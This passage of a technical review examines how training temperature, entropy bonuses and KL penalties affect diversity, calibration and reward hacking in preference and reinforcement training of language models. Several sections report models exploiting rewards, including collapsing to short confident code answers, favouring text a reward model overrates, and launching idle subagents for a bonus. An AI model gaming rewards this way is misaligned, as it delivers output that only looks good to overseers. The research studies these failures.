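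The paper's method, ERPO, replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on changes in the probabilities that the model assigns to the training prompts. It also gives more weight to prompts that were likely under the original model. ERPO reached 78.4% and 80.2% at step 240. Entropy does not explain the improvement, because the penalty and the weighting each beat GRPO on average at temperatures up to 1.0 when used alone, although the penalty raised entropy from 0.51 to 0.57 and the weighting lowered it to 0.28.

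In longer runs, entropy jumped suddenly when the model collapsed, even though no bonus rewarded higher entropy. This makes the correlation in the Pythia experiments harder to interpret, because rising entropy can be a symptom of a model's failure as well as a cause.

### Finding exploits or diluting them

Wider exploration could increase or reduce reward hacking. A model that samples more widely may find more responses that the reward model overrates, which training then reinforces. But spreading probability more widely may also prevent the model from concentrating on any one exploit.

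Coverage arithmetic supports the first hypothesis because it applies equally to exploits and good responses. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in 100,000 and a single ordinary response has the remaining probability. A run with 30,000 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt would sample the exploit about twice at a training temperature of 1.0 and about 110 times at 1.5.

Spreading probability over more responses can dilute exploits when there are few of them, but it does little when they far outnumber honest responses. Suppose 1,000 honest responses each earn a reward of 0 and a single exploit earns 2. Under the maximum-entropy objective, the exploit takes almost all the probability at $\alpha = 0.1$ but only 5% at $\alpha = 0.5$, so the second hypothesis holds. Now suppose there are a million exploits that each earn 2, for example because the reward model overrates many kinds of garbled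 text. They take more than 99.99% of the probability at $\alpha = 0.5$, and even an unlimited entropy weight would leave them with 99.9%, because there are 1,000 times as many of them as honest responses.

A reference model changes this calculation because the result then depends on how likely the exploits were before training. If the million exploits together had a reference probability of one in a million, a KL coefficient of 0.5 would leave them with about 0.005% of the probability after training. At a coefficient of 0.1, they would still dominate. This fits the two main experiments, since the Pythia runs had no reference model to penalize strange text and the image runs had one. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that the fit is only suggestive. The argument also doesn't cover the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues describe, where very rare responses can have enormous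 rewards.

Unlike raising the entropy weight, raising the training temperature does not change the optimum of the objective. It can make exploits easier to find without adding a lasting penalty for policies that concentrate on them.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, varied the training temperature while using a reward that a model can easily exploit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming problems and rewarded it for being confident in its own tokens instead of running the code. All four confidence measures they tested gave early gains, and one reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench by step 30, above the 15.4% that GRPO with real test cases reached by step 100. The models then learned to write short, confident answers. Average length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, and confidence rose on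 both right and wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues compared training temperatures of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. They found that temperature affected how quickly the models collapsed but did not prevent collapse, and they recommend a high temperature for anyone who uses such rewards early in training. This supports the second hypothesis only in part. The models exploited the reward by lowering their entropy, which a higher temperature directly counteracts. A higher temperature also makes each update change the sampling odds less, so the delay may partly reflect slower learning. A higher temperature could have the opposite effect if the reward model overrates unusual text, because the model being trained would produce more of that text.

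## Experiments on diversity and calibration

Diversity and calibration both depend on how sharply preference training concentrates a model's probabilities. A model that puts 99.9% of its probability on one way of opening a story will tell much the same story every time, and one that puts 99.9% on a quiz answer is overconfident unless such answers are almost always right. But a model can have either property without the other. It could phrase an answer in ten different ways and wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten. It could also give the same right answer every time, with full confidence, and be perfectly calibrated with no diversity.

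The experiments with DPO variants below train models on learned preferences but often test them on mathematics or code. The experiments with GRPO mostly use verifiable rewards.

### Trading quality for diversity

The main setting in Slocum and colleagues' soft preference learning (SPL) is the entropy ratio, which is the entropy weight $\alpha$ divided by the cross-entropy weight $\beta$. Ordinary DPO has a ratio of 1, and a higher ratio favours more varied output.

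Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF at eight ratios from 1 to 11, for 5,000 steps with eight pairs per step. They compared the resulting models with the DPO model sampled at evaluation temperatures from 1.0 to 1.5. They also sampled with truncation at higher temperatures, up to 1.7 with top-p, 2.5 with top-k and 4 with min-p, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's, here a tenth. Above these maximum temperatures, the text was nearly always incoherent.

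Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 500 held-out prompts. The team measured diversity by the distance between the responses' embeddings and by GPT-4o-mini's separate ratings of how much their logic and their content differed. They measured quality by the score from a separate reward model, the likelihood of the text under the reference model, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 mostly technical requests. Pairing each diversity measure with each quality measure gives nine trade-offs. SPL beat DPO with plain temperature scaling on all nine and beat every sampling method on six.

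A small test with 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative illustrates the trade-off. DPO often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. At an evaluation temperature of 1.4, the details varied more, but the stories contained many non-words. SPL at a ratio of 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

SPL also loses quality as the ratio rises, although even at 11 its output was never mostly nonsense. Adjusting it takes more compute, because each ratio needs its own training run, while a user can change the temperature or truncation with every request. The automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weakness because it tended to rate garbled responses as less diverse in content.

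The judge can also overstate diversity. Slocum and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements, and GPT-4o-mini scored how far each response agreed with the statement. For the median statement, SPL at a ratio of 2 and DPO at a temperature of 1.4 had a similar spread of opinions, and both had a wider spread than DPO at 1.0. But GPT-4o-mini scored one of the DPO responses at 1.4 as "strongly agree" even though it broke down into fragments of text, so some of the measured spread may be noise.

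### Many attempts at hard problems

Variety should help most when a model can make many attempts and a checker picks out a correct one. To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained a supervised version of Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, then sampled 128 solutions per mathematics problem. The problems came from GSM8K, which is at grade-school level, and MATH, which is harder. The table gives the percentage of the hardest problems in each benchmark that the model solved at least once.

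| Model | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 1.0 | 1.43 | 48.8 | 0.86 | 28.0 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 1.24 | 54.1 | 0.85 | 30.6 |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 0.59 | 21.7 | 0.35 | 21.3 |
| SPL, ratio 1.1 | 1.24 | 58.3 | 0.78 | 29.2 |
| SPL, ratio 1.2 | 0.91 | 43.1 | 0.85 | 31.9 |

The best SPL model beat the best DPO setting by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. The best ratio differed between the two datasets, and on GSM8K a ratio of 1.2 did worse than plain DPO. The hard problems are a subset of a random sample of 200 per dataset, so a gap of a few points may reflect only a handful of problems. With min-p sampling added to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems. Better truncation may therefore provide much of SPL's advantage over plain temperature scaling.

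On problems of medium difficulty, DPO at a temperature of 1.0 performed best at every number of attempts. A hypothetical example shows why the benefit is limited to hard problems. Suppose a flatter distribution lowers the success rate per attempt from 30% to 20% on an easy problem and raises it from 0.1% to 1% on a hard one. With one attempt each, the average falls from 15% to 10.5%. With 128 attempts each, the model still almost certainly solves the easy problem, and its chance of solving the hard one rises from 12% to 72%. Repetition also wastes attempts. Among 128 DPO solutions, 30–40% duplicated an earlier one. SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

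Omura and colleagues instead lowered the entropy ratio below 1 with H-DPO. They also trained a supervised Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, with three seeds per setting. The table gives average scores on mathematics (GSM8K), code (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and instruction following (IFEval), along with the entropy at an evaluation temperature of 1.

| Entropy ratio | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
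|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

Mild sharpening improved all four scores. The most convincing gain was 1.9 points on HumanEval at 0.95, with a spread of about 0.4 across seeds. On GSM8K, the spread was 1.2 to 2.3 points, about as large as the gains. At 0.8, the HumanEval score fell below DPO's.

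Surprisingly, the sharper models also did well with many attempts. On GSM8K, ratios below 1 generally gave a higher pass@k than DPO. For most values of k, DPO did best at an evaluation temperature of 0.5, while the model with a ratio of 0.8 did best at 1.0 when k was large. On MMLU-Pro, a sharper model also lost less accuracy at higher temperatures, so at the same score its output had more entropy. Training for less entropy can therefore leave more usable variety if the user raises the temperature. On HumanEval, however, sharpening made little difference at large k, and beyond 100 attempts a ratio of 1.1 did better than DPO.

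The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Omura and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks, while SPL's gains came only from the hardest problems, and Slocum and colleagues also found that more entropy hurt on easier ones. The H-DPO result is more striking given the difference in KL coefficients. Omura and colleagues kept the 0.01 of the published Zephyr recipe, while Slocum and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.1. The H-DPO models thus gained from extra sharpening even though their objective already had a much sharper optimum.

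### Variety that temperature cannot restore

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri et al., 2026) measures how varied a model's responses remain after GRPO training. In one task, MuSiQue, the model gets 20 paragraphs and a question that takes two to four steps to answer. Each response receives five scores, four for citing the right paragraphs and one for the answer. Two responses count as distinct only if their scores differ, so rewording alone does not count.

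Before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave at least two distinct responses in 45.4% of groups of three. After GRPO on a weighted average of the five scores, it did so in 10.8%. Both evaluations used a sampling temperature of 0.7 without truncation, so the drop in diversity came from training.

Their alternative, Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), changes what the trainer rewards. The model writes three answers in one rollout, so each answer can differ from the ones before it. The trainer draws 100 random weightings of the scores, finds the best of the three answers under each weighting, and averages these best results. In a simpler case with two scores and two answers, two copies of an answer that scores 0.6 on both criteria earn 0.6. A pair in which one answer scores 1 and 0 and the other scores 0 and 1 earns 0.75 on average, although each answer alone averages only 0.5.

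VPO raised the share of groups with distinct responses to 85.3%. This figure is not fully comparable with the other two, because VPO prompts the model to give different answers and includes its earlier answers in the context. The expected best score among 30 answers is a better comparison, at 0.728 for GRPO and 0.832 for VPO. A simpler method that rewards the best of several independent samples under the usual fixed weighting reached 0.802, so most of the gain did not require random weightings.

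The team then used separate training runs to check whether a higher evaluation temperature would close the gap. The table shows the best score among 30 answers on MuSiQue and on EUREQA, where the model must identify five hidden people, places or works from a chain of clues.

| Task and method | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, GRPO | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.781 | 0.788 |
| MuSiQue, VPO | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.865 |
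| EUREQA, GRPO | 0.251 | 0.262 | 0.270 | 0.273 |
| EUREQA, VPO | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.287 |

On MuSiQue, raising the temperature to 1.5 helped both methods equally and left the gap between them at almost 0.08, so it recovered little of the missing variety. On EUREQA, it cut the gap from 0.034 to 0.014, which is less than the standard deviation of VPO's score, so it recovered perhaps most of the missing variety there.

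A maze task shows how completely diversity can be lost. The model has to plan a route that collects gold and diamonds, which lie in different corners, but no route within the step limit can reach both. After GRPO, the best of 30 routes scored 0.432, the same as the best of three. The untrained model's best of 30 averaged 0.714, higher than any trained model's, including VPO's 0.593.

Whether temperature can restore variety depends on how far training has lowered the probability of the alternatives and on how many other tokens the temperature affects. Suppose training gives a useful first step a probability of 0.1% and its only alternative 99.9%. Raising the useful step to 10% requires a temperature of about 3.1. If the rest of the solution has 100 routine tokens, each with one wrong alternative at 0.1%, the same temperature raises every wrong alternative to 10%. The chance of sampling all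 100 correctly is then about 1 in 38,000. A single-letter answer has no later tokens, so even a large change in temperature can't cause these errors.

On MuSiQue, however, VPO's single answers scored 0.663 on average, compared with 0.735 for GRPO. VPO also did not help with a learned reward. When the team trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback prompts with a reward model that rates five qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, VPO's best of about 50 responses scored 0.776 and GRPO's scored 0.779. The five ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 across VPO's responses, so different weightings favoured much the same response. Preference training may therefore need a different source of variety, unless the reward model can separate the qualities that people disagree about.

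### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, and researchers have since found the same problem in many open models. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the trained model's low entropy causes this problem. They gave their UltraFeedback models multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They measured a model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D, rescaled to sum to one.

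The DPO model was less well calibrated than the supervised model it started from. Raising the entropy ratio reduced calibration error, and at the higher ratios the error was lower than the supervised model's, with similar accuracy. Ratios slightly above 1 gave both higher accuracy and lower calibration error than DPO. Since only the ratio changed, this is good evidence that sharpening during preference training causes overconfidence. It is weaker evidence that retraining is the remedy, because the entropy ratio acts like an evaluation temperature on one-token answers, as shown earlier, and the comparison did not include DPO with a fitted temperature.

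The standard remedy for miscalibration, post-hoc temperature scaling, doesn't change the model's weights. A developer takes a set of questions with known answers, finds the temperature at which the model's confidence best fits those answers, and divides the logits by that temperature from then on. This can't change which option the model ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference training can affect multiple-choice answers because the amplification of majority preferences described earlier carries over to unfamiliar choices. On their account, the model also assigns high probability to one of A, B, C and D, whether or not that letter is correct.

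Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the finished model to predict the correct letter on 3,000 questions. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct letter, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. A model that puts 99% on a wrong option and splits the rest equally has a loss of 5.7, while one that puts 25% on each of the four options has a loss of 1.4.

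Xiao and colleagues tested the remedy on another 2,000 questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they had not used for training. The table shows expected calibration error for the original model, with a fitted temperature, and after CFT.

| Model | Same datasets | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.113 → 0.024 | 0.121 → 0.068 → 0.069 |
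| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.060 → 0.038 | 0.085 → 0.022 → 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 → 0.067 → 0.054 | 0.133 → 0.116 → 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 → 0.080 → 0.065 | 0.132 → 0.099 → 0.042 |

CFT gave the lowest calibration error on the familiar datasets for all four models, and it raised accuracy there by 1 to 4 points. But temperature scaling achieved most of this reduction in error on three of the models, with far less computation. It also did better than CFT on all four when Xiao and colleagues measured the calibration of every option's probability, not just the chosen option's.

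A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by less than 2 points, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to the training datasets. The second version's calibration error on the familiar datasets was 0.090, well above CFT's 0.024. Xiao and colleagues explain this trade-off between accuracy and calibration with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero calibration error. They say more accurate models can't be perfectly calibrated. This follows from the definition, so the theory is of little practical use without a way to find the threshold for a given model.

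### Whether a fitted temperature transfers

A temperature fitted on medical questions may be wrong for history questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied code reasoning) treats this as the main weakness of temperature scaling. The results of Xiao and colleagues support this view only in part. On ARC-Challenge, the temperature fitted on other datasets cut the error by 74% for Vicuna and 44% for Llama, but by only 25% for Mistral and 12% for Olmo.

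Jin and colleagues propose CALM, which changes the weights so that one adjustment works across domains. It gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset. An inner optimisation trains the model on correct answers with these settings in the loss. An outer optimisation chooses the settings that maximise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, and it doesn't need the answers to them. They expect this to work because preference-trained models are usually overconfident, so raising entropy moves them towards calibration.

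Entropy alone can't determine where to stop, because it is highest when a model gives each of four options 25%. CALM uses the inner training loss to prevent this uniform distribution. Jin and colleagues report that the method produces good calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the clearest advantages in domains outside the training data.

### Confidence after GRPO, DPO and supervised training

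In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps on the same seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO, and compared the results. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DPO used pairs built from known answers, so neither method learned from human preferences.

For classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "Yes" against "No" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The reported metrics are expected calibration error and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

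| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |

Xie and colleagues argue that supervised training teaches calibrated confidence and that training on rewards destroys it. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model judges whether answers are correct, and 70% of a group of answers that look alike to it are. If it gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, saying "Yes" 70% of the time yields 0.58 on average, while always saying "Yes" yields 0.70. Reward training therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" to 100%, whereas the supervised loss is lowest when that probability is 70%.

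The results support the first half of their argument better than the second. Calibration error fell after GRPO and DPO too, although the paper's abstract says that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to higher accuracy. On the four classification tasks, the GRPO model was so confident that its calibration error was within about a point of its error rate, so each extra correct answer reduced both. The experiment also shows only that further reinforcement learning did not repair the damage. It cannot show that reinforcement learning caused it, because the starting model had already been trained that way.

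Another weakness of the DPO result is that the rejected response for mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string. Training on these pairs teaches the model to prefer an answer over an empty response but gives it little information about which answers are wrong. On GSM8K, DPO's AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

The comparison did not include temperature scaling, but the detailed results suggest what it could achieve. Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table shows accuracy and average confidence for the middle groups, from least to most confident.

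| Group | Before training | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% right, 23% confident | 17% right, 0% confident | 15% right, 23% confident |
| 4 | 34% right, 98% confident | 30% right, 0% confident | 23% right, 31% confident |
| 5 | 45% right, 100% confident | 44% right, 1% confident | 44% right, 46% confident |
| 6 | 59% right, 100% confident | 67% right, 96% confident | 64% right, 64% confident |

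A temperature can move confidence in a yes-or-no question towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it can't turn the starting model's 98% in group 4 into 34%. After GRPO, confidence jumps from near zero to near one at about the point where accuracy passes 50%, so a single temperature should correct much more of the remaining error. But because temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of answers by their probability of "Yes", it could not have raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.829 to 0.908, as supervised training did. That gain probably came from new information, since the supervised data included the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong.

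Better calibration also helped the model decide when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues had it do so only when its confidence fell below a threshold. With the supervised model, looking up documents for 58% of the questions captured 95% of the accuracy gained by doing so for every question. With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence.

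None of these calibration experiments varies the training temperature, although the rescaling effect described earlier suggests it could matter. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers, is right 80% of the time and gives its choice 80% confidence at its training temperature. If that temperature was 1.5, its confidence at an evaluation temperature of 1 would be 89%. If it was 0.7, its confidence would be 73%. Evaluating each model at its own training temperature would remove this effect and show whether exploration itself had changed the calibration.

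### Does RLHF cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to one or a few kinds of response. Researchers disagree about its cause. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty used in RLHF and DPO. Their conference slides add that models with only supervised fine-tuning do not lose diversity, citing two studies from 2023. Omura and colleagues object instead that the KL penalty can keep too much of the reference model's spread.

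The formula for the optimum largely resolves this disagreement. In the formula, the narrowing results from a small KL coefficient, so a weak penalty is a more accurate explanation than the penalty itself. The GRPO runs of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues are consistent with this. Variety collapsed in those runs with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, even on MuSiQue, where training used no human preferences. RLHF can therefore cause mode collapse, but so can other training that maximises a reward.

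On MuSiQue, some of the lost variety was also not worth keeping, because most of the untrained model's diversity came from poor answers. GRPO cut the number of distinct responses among 30 from 4.04 to 1.33, but the number of distinct responses with at least half the maximum score rose from 0.88 to 1.09. VPO reached 2.44 on this stricter count, so GRPO still missed much useful variety.

The evidence is less clear on which training stage reduces diversity. The SPL experiments point to preference training, since DPO worsened a supervised model's calibration and a higher entropy ratio reversed the effect. But supervised training may sometimes hurt calibration too. Xiao and colleagues class Vicuna-7B as an RLHF model, although its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Its calibration error of 0.142 suggests that a model can become overconfident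 without reward training of its own, perhaps by imitating a model that has had it.

The Qwen3 model in the MuSiQue experiment had already been through its developer's post-training, so the fall from 45.4% to 10.8% measures only what one further round of GRPO removed. To find out how much each stage contributes, researchers would need to test checkpoints of one model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, using the same prompts and evaluation temperature.

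## What developers report doing

A developer's technical report shows which settings one team chose for an expensive run, but rarely how other settings would have performed. The runs below often mix learned preferences with verifiable rewards.

### Three ways to move the temperature

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, lowered the sampling temperature between two stages of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first stage at a temperature of 1.0, mainly on reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards. The team then repeated supervised training on a mix of reasoning and general text. The second reinforcement learning stage, which also aimed to make the model more helpful and harmless, used a temperature of 0.7 because higher temperatures led to incoherent text.

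The arithmetic of long responses makes this plausible. In the earlier example of 1,000 near-certain tokens, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raises the chance of writing them all without an error from 37% to 95%. But the prompts and the starting weights also changed between the stages. Fresh supervised training may have left the model less sharp than at the end of the first stage. If its logits were 0.7 times as far apart, sampling at 0.7 would give the same probabilities as sampling the sharper model at 1.0, and the amount of exploration would not have changed.

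Moonshot AI gradually lowered the temperature within a single run. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) calls a high temperature early in training "crucial" for tasks such as creative writing and complex reasoning, because it helps the model find good strategies before it settles on one. Later in training, and at evaluation, a high temperature makes the output unreliable. The description gives no starting value, final value or rate of decay.

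Creative writing has no answer to check, so Kimi K2 ranks its own responses in pairs using written rubrics, some designed to prevent reward hacking. The temperature schedule is therefore relevant to preference training, although it also covers reasoning tasks. The symbol $\tau$ in the Kimi K2 loss is not a sampling temperature but the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. Kimi K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. The temperature decay may have contributed to this, but so may the data, the rubrics and the trillion-parameter model. The win rate also does not measure variety.

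The developers of GLM-4.5, another open model from 2025, raised the temperature instead. They did so in training on reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, where they found that a fixed temperature explores too little once the model's output distribution has narrowed. Their rule has three steps:

1. Train until the average reward of the rollouts levels off.
2. Test the current model on held-out problems at a range of temperatures.
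3. Continue training at the highest temperature that scores no more than 1% below the best one.

The scores in this table are invented to show how the rule works.

| Temperature | First plateau (invented) | Second plateau (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70.6 | 75.8 |
| 1.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| 1.1 | 70.7 | 76.1 |
| 1.2 | 70.2 | 75.9 |
| 1.3 | 68.9 | 75.5 |
| 1.4 | 65.8 | 74.6 |

At the first plateau, the best score is 71.0. The rule gives a temperature of 1.1 if "1%" means one percent of that score (a limit of 70.3), or 1.2 if it means one percentage point (a limit of 70.0). By the second plateau, the model's output distribution is sharper and its score drops less at high temperatures, so the rule gives 1.3 on either reading.

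The margin is also small compared with the noise in a typical test. At 71% accuracy, a score from 500 independent answers has a standard error of 2 points. Reducing the standard error of the difference between two temperatures to half a point would take about 16,500 answers at each, though testing both on the same problems would reduce this number. The rule also limits the damage from a higher temperature without measuring the benefit, so a temperature that reduces accuracy by 0.9% is acceptable even if it yields nothing new.

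None of the three descriptions includes an ablation of the temperature. The GLM-4.5 team supports several related choices, such as the order of easy and hard problems, with comparison curves from a smaller model, but shows no such curve for its temperature rule.

### Whether the three recipes conflict

DeepSeek's change addressed incoherent text, Moonshot's addressed unreliable output at the end of training, and the GLM-4.5 rule addressed collapsed entropy. A developer could have all three problems in one project and reasonably use a different temperature for each. But the recipes conflict late in a long run on reasoning tasks, when Moonshot would lower the temperature and the GLM-4.5 team would raise it.

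Training also sharpens the model, which makes the conflict larger than the difference in temperatures alone. Suppose a run begins with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens and a temperature of 1.2, which gives an entropy of 0.90 nats. Training then doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0. If the temperature stays at 1.2, entropy falls to 0.56. If the temperature is lowered to 0.8, entropy falls to 0.30. Keeping entropy at 0.90 would require a temperature of 2.4. A decaying temperature therefore adds to the loss of exploration caused by training, while a rising one offsets it.

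The decay might still produce a better final model for a reason unrelated to exploration. If a developer plans to deploy a model at a low temperature, a decaying schedule matches the last part of training to the conditions of use. The controlled tests described earlier did not settle whether a rising or decaying schedule is better.

In its 2023 work on Llama 2, Meta found an effect similar to the one behind the GLM-4.5 rule. After RLHF, the best temperature for drawing between 10 and 100 responses to a prompt rose to 1.2–1.3. Sharpening would have this effect. If RLHF had moved all the logits 25% further apart, a temperature of 1.25 would restore the original probabilities. But Meta judged the samples by their reward-model scores, so the best temperature could partly reflect responses that the reward model overrated.

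RLHF Workflow, a 2024 open recipe for iterative preference training, mixes responses sampled at temperatures of 1.0 and 0.7 and picks preference pairs from eight responses. As with any mix of temperatures, responses sampled at the higher temperature may more often be the rejected ones in their pairs.

A pilot test in *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) gives another reason to avoid a high training temperature. The model, which transcribes documents, sometimes repeats itself until it reaches the 6,144-token limit. The reward can penalise these responses only if they appear in the rollouts. They made up 7.5% of samples at a temperature of 0.6, 5.3% at 0.8 and 1.4% at 1.0. After early runs at 1.0, the model repeated itself under greedy decoding as much as it had before training. The team chose 0.8 to keep some of these failures in the training data while still allowing varied answers.

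With 16 rollouts per prompt and independent failures, 58% of groups would contain at least one unfinished response at a temperature of 0.8, compared with 20% at 1.0. The added randomness breaks repetition loops, which hides a fault that returns when users sample at a low temperature. The team notes that other settings also differed between its early runs, so the link between a temperature of 1.0 and the lack of improvement is uncertain. The task does not involve learned preferences, but preference training could have a similar problem with any fault that appears mainly at low temperatures, such as stock phrases.

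### How long to train on preference rewards

DeepSeek limited both the temperature and the time its model spent on preference rewards. The second stage of *DeepSeek-R1* had 1,700 steps, and the team used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The supplementary material gives an example in which the helpfulness reward model's score rises during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

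The team had trained this reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. As precautions, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times with the two responses in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. Because the preferences came from an AI judge, any consistent bias in its verdicts would pass into the reward model.

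Codeforces results are an imperfect test of reward hacking. A model could lose some programming skill while becoming more helpful in conversation, as it might after ordinary training on conversations. Human ratings of helpfulness over the same steps would distinguish a real gain in helpfulness from reward hacking.

The KL penalty probably gave little protection. The first stage used a coefficient of 0.001, and the second kept most of the first stage's settings. At that coefficient, a lead of one reward point multiplies a response's odds at the optimum by $e^{1000}$. In the first stage, the team also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum in each of $m$ such periods, the result would be

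$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{m\,r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the same as dividing the KL coefficient by $m$. Stopping early was a more effective limit than the penalty, because a real run takes many steps to approach this optimum.

The length of the RLHF stage differed widely between two successive NVIDIA models. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), it ran for 800 to 900 steps, with eight rollouts per prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reported about 30 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt, a temperature of 1.0, no truncation, no entropy bonus and a KL coefficient of 0.03. Even with this larger coefficient, a one-point lead in reward would multiply a response's odds by about 300 trillion at the optimum, so stopping after about 30 steps may again be the main safeguard.

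NVIDIA changed the sampler substantially. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the older settings remove C and give an entropy of 0.44 nats, while the newer ones keep all three and give 0.83. But NVIDIA also improved the supervised data and moved RLHF to a different point in the training sequence, so the two reports can't show whether the higher temperature helped.

A stage can run longer if the reward is harder to exploit. The GLM-4.5 team combined fixed rules with a reward model and a model that writes critiques, and saw no clear evidence of reward hacking in about 1,000 steps of training on complex instructions. Several newer projects rely more on generative reward models, which reason in words before giving a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA trained partly on human preferences. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaces conventional reward models with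 the model being trained, which judges responses using rubrics. DeepSeek also trains that judging ability with reinforcement learning.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on GLM-4.5's successor, notes that generative reward models are harder to exploit but that their scores vary more. This matters for the training temperature because GRPO rescales score differences within a group. If a noisy judge scores four equally good responses 7, 7, 7 and 8, GRPO gives them the same advantages as if the last had been right and the others wrong. A higher temperature could help by producing differences in quality that exceed the noise.

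*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a different kind of exploration bonus. The model can divide a task among several subagents, and the team added a small reward for launching them so that the model would explore this option instead of doing everything in sequence. A model can exploit that reward by launching many subagents with no useful work to do, so the team added a second reward for subtasks that the subagents complete. The team then annealed both rewards to zero over the run. An entropy bonus could follow the same schedule, so that random text earns no extra reward by the end of training.

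### What the newer reports disclose

The table lists the values each developer reports for a stage that uses preferences, or for the nearest related stage. A dash means the description of the stage gives no value. The last row comes from *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which covers five separate runs on tasks such as software engineering and reading charts.

| Model and stage | Training temperature | Truncation | Other settings |
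|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, second stage | 0.7 | – | Preference rewards in last 400 steps |
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, checkable and subjective tasks | High, then decays | – | Penalty towards previous version |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | Rises at plateaus | – | No KL penalty |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF | 0.6 | Top-p 0.95 | 8 rollouts, 800–900 steps |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, RLHF | 1.0 | None | 16 rollouts, KL coefficient 0.03, no entropy bonus |
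| *Kimi K2.5*, joint training | – | – | Penalty towards previous version |
| *GLM-5*, general training | – | – | Rules and two kinds of reward model |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialist models | Refers to earlier work | – | GRPO |
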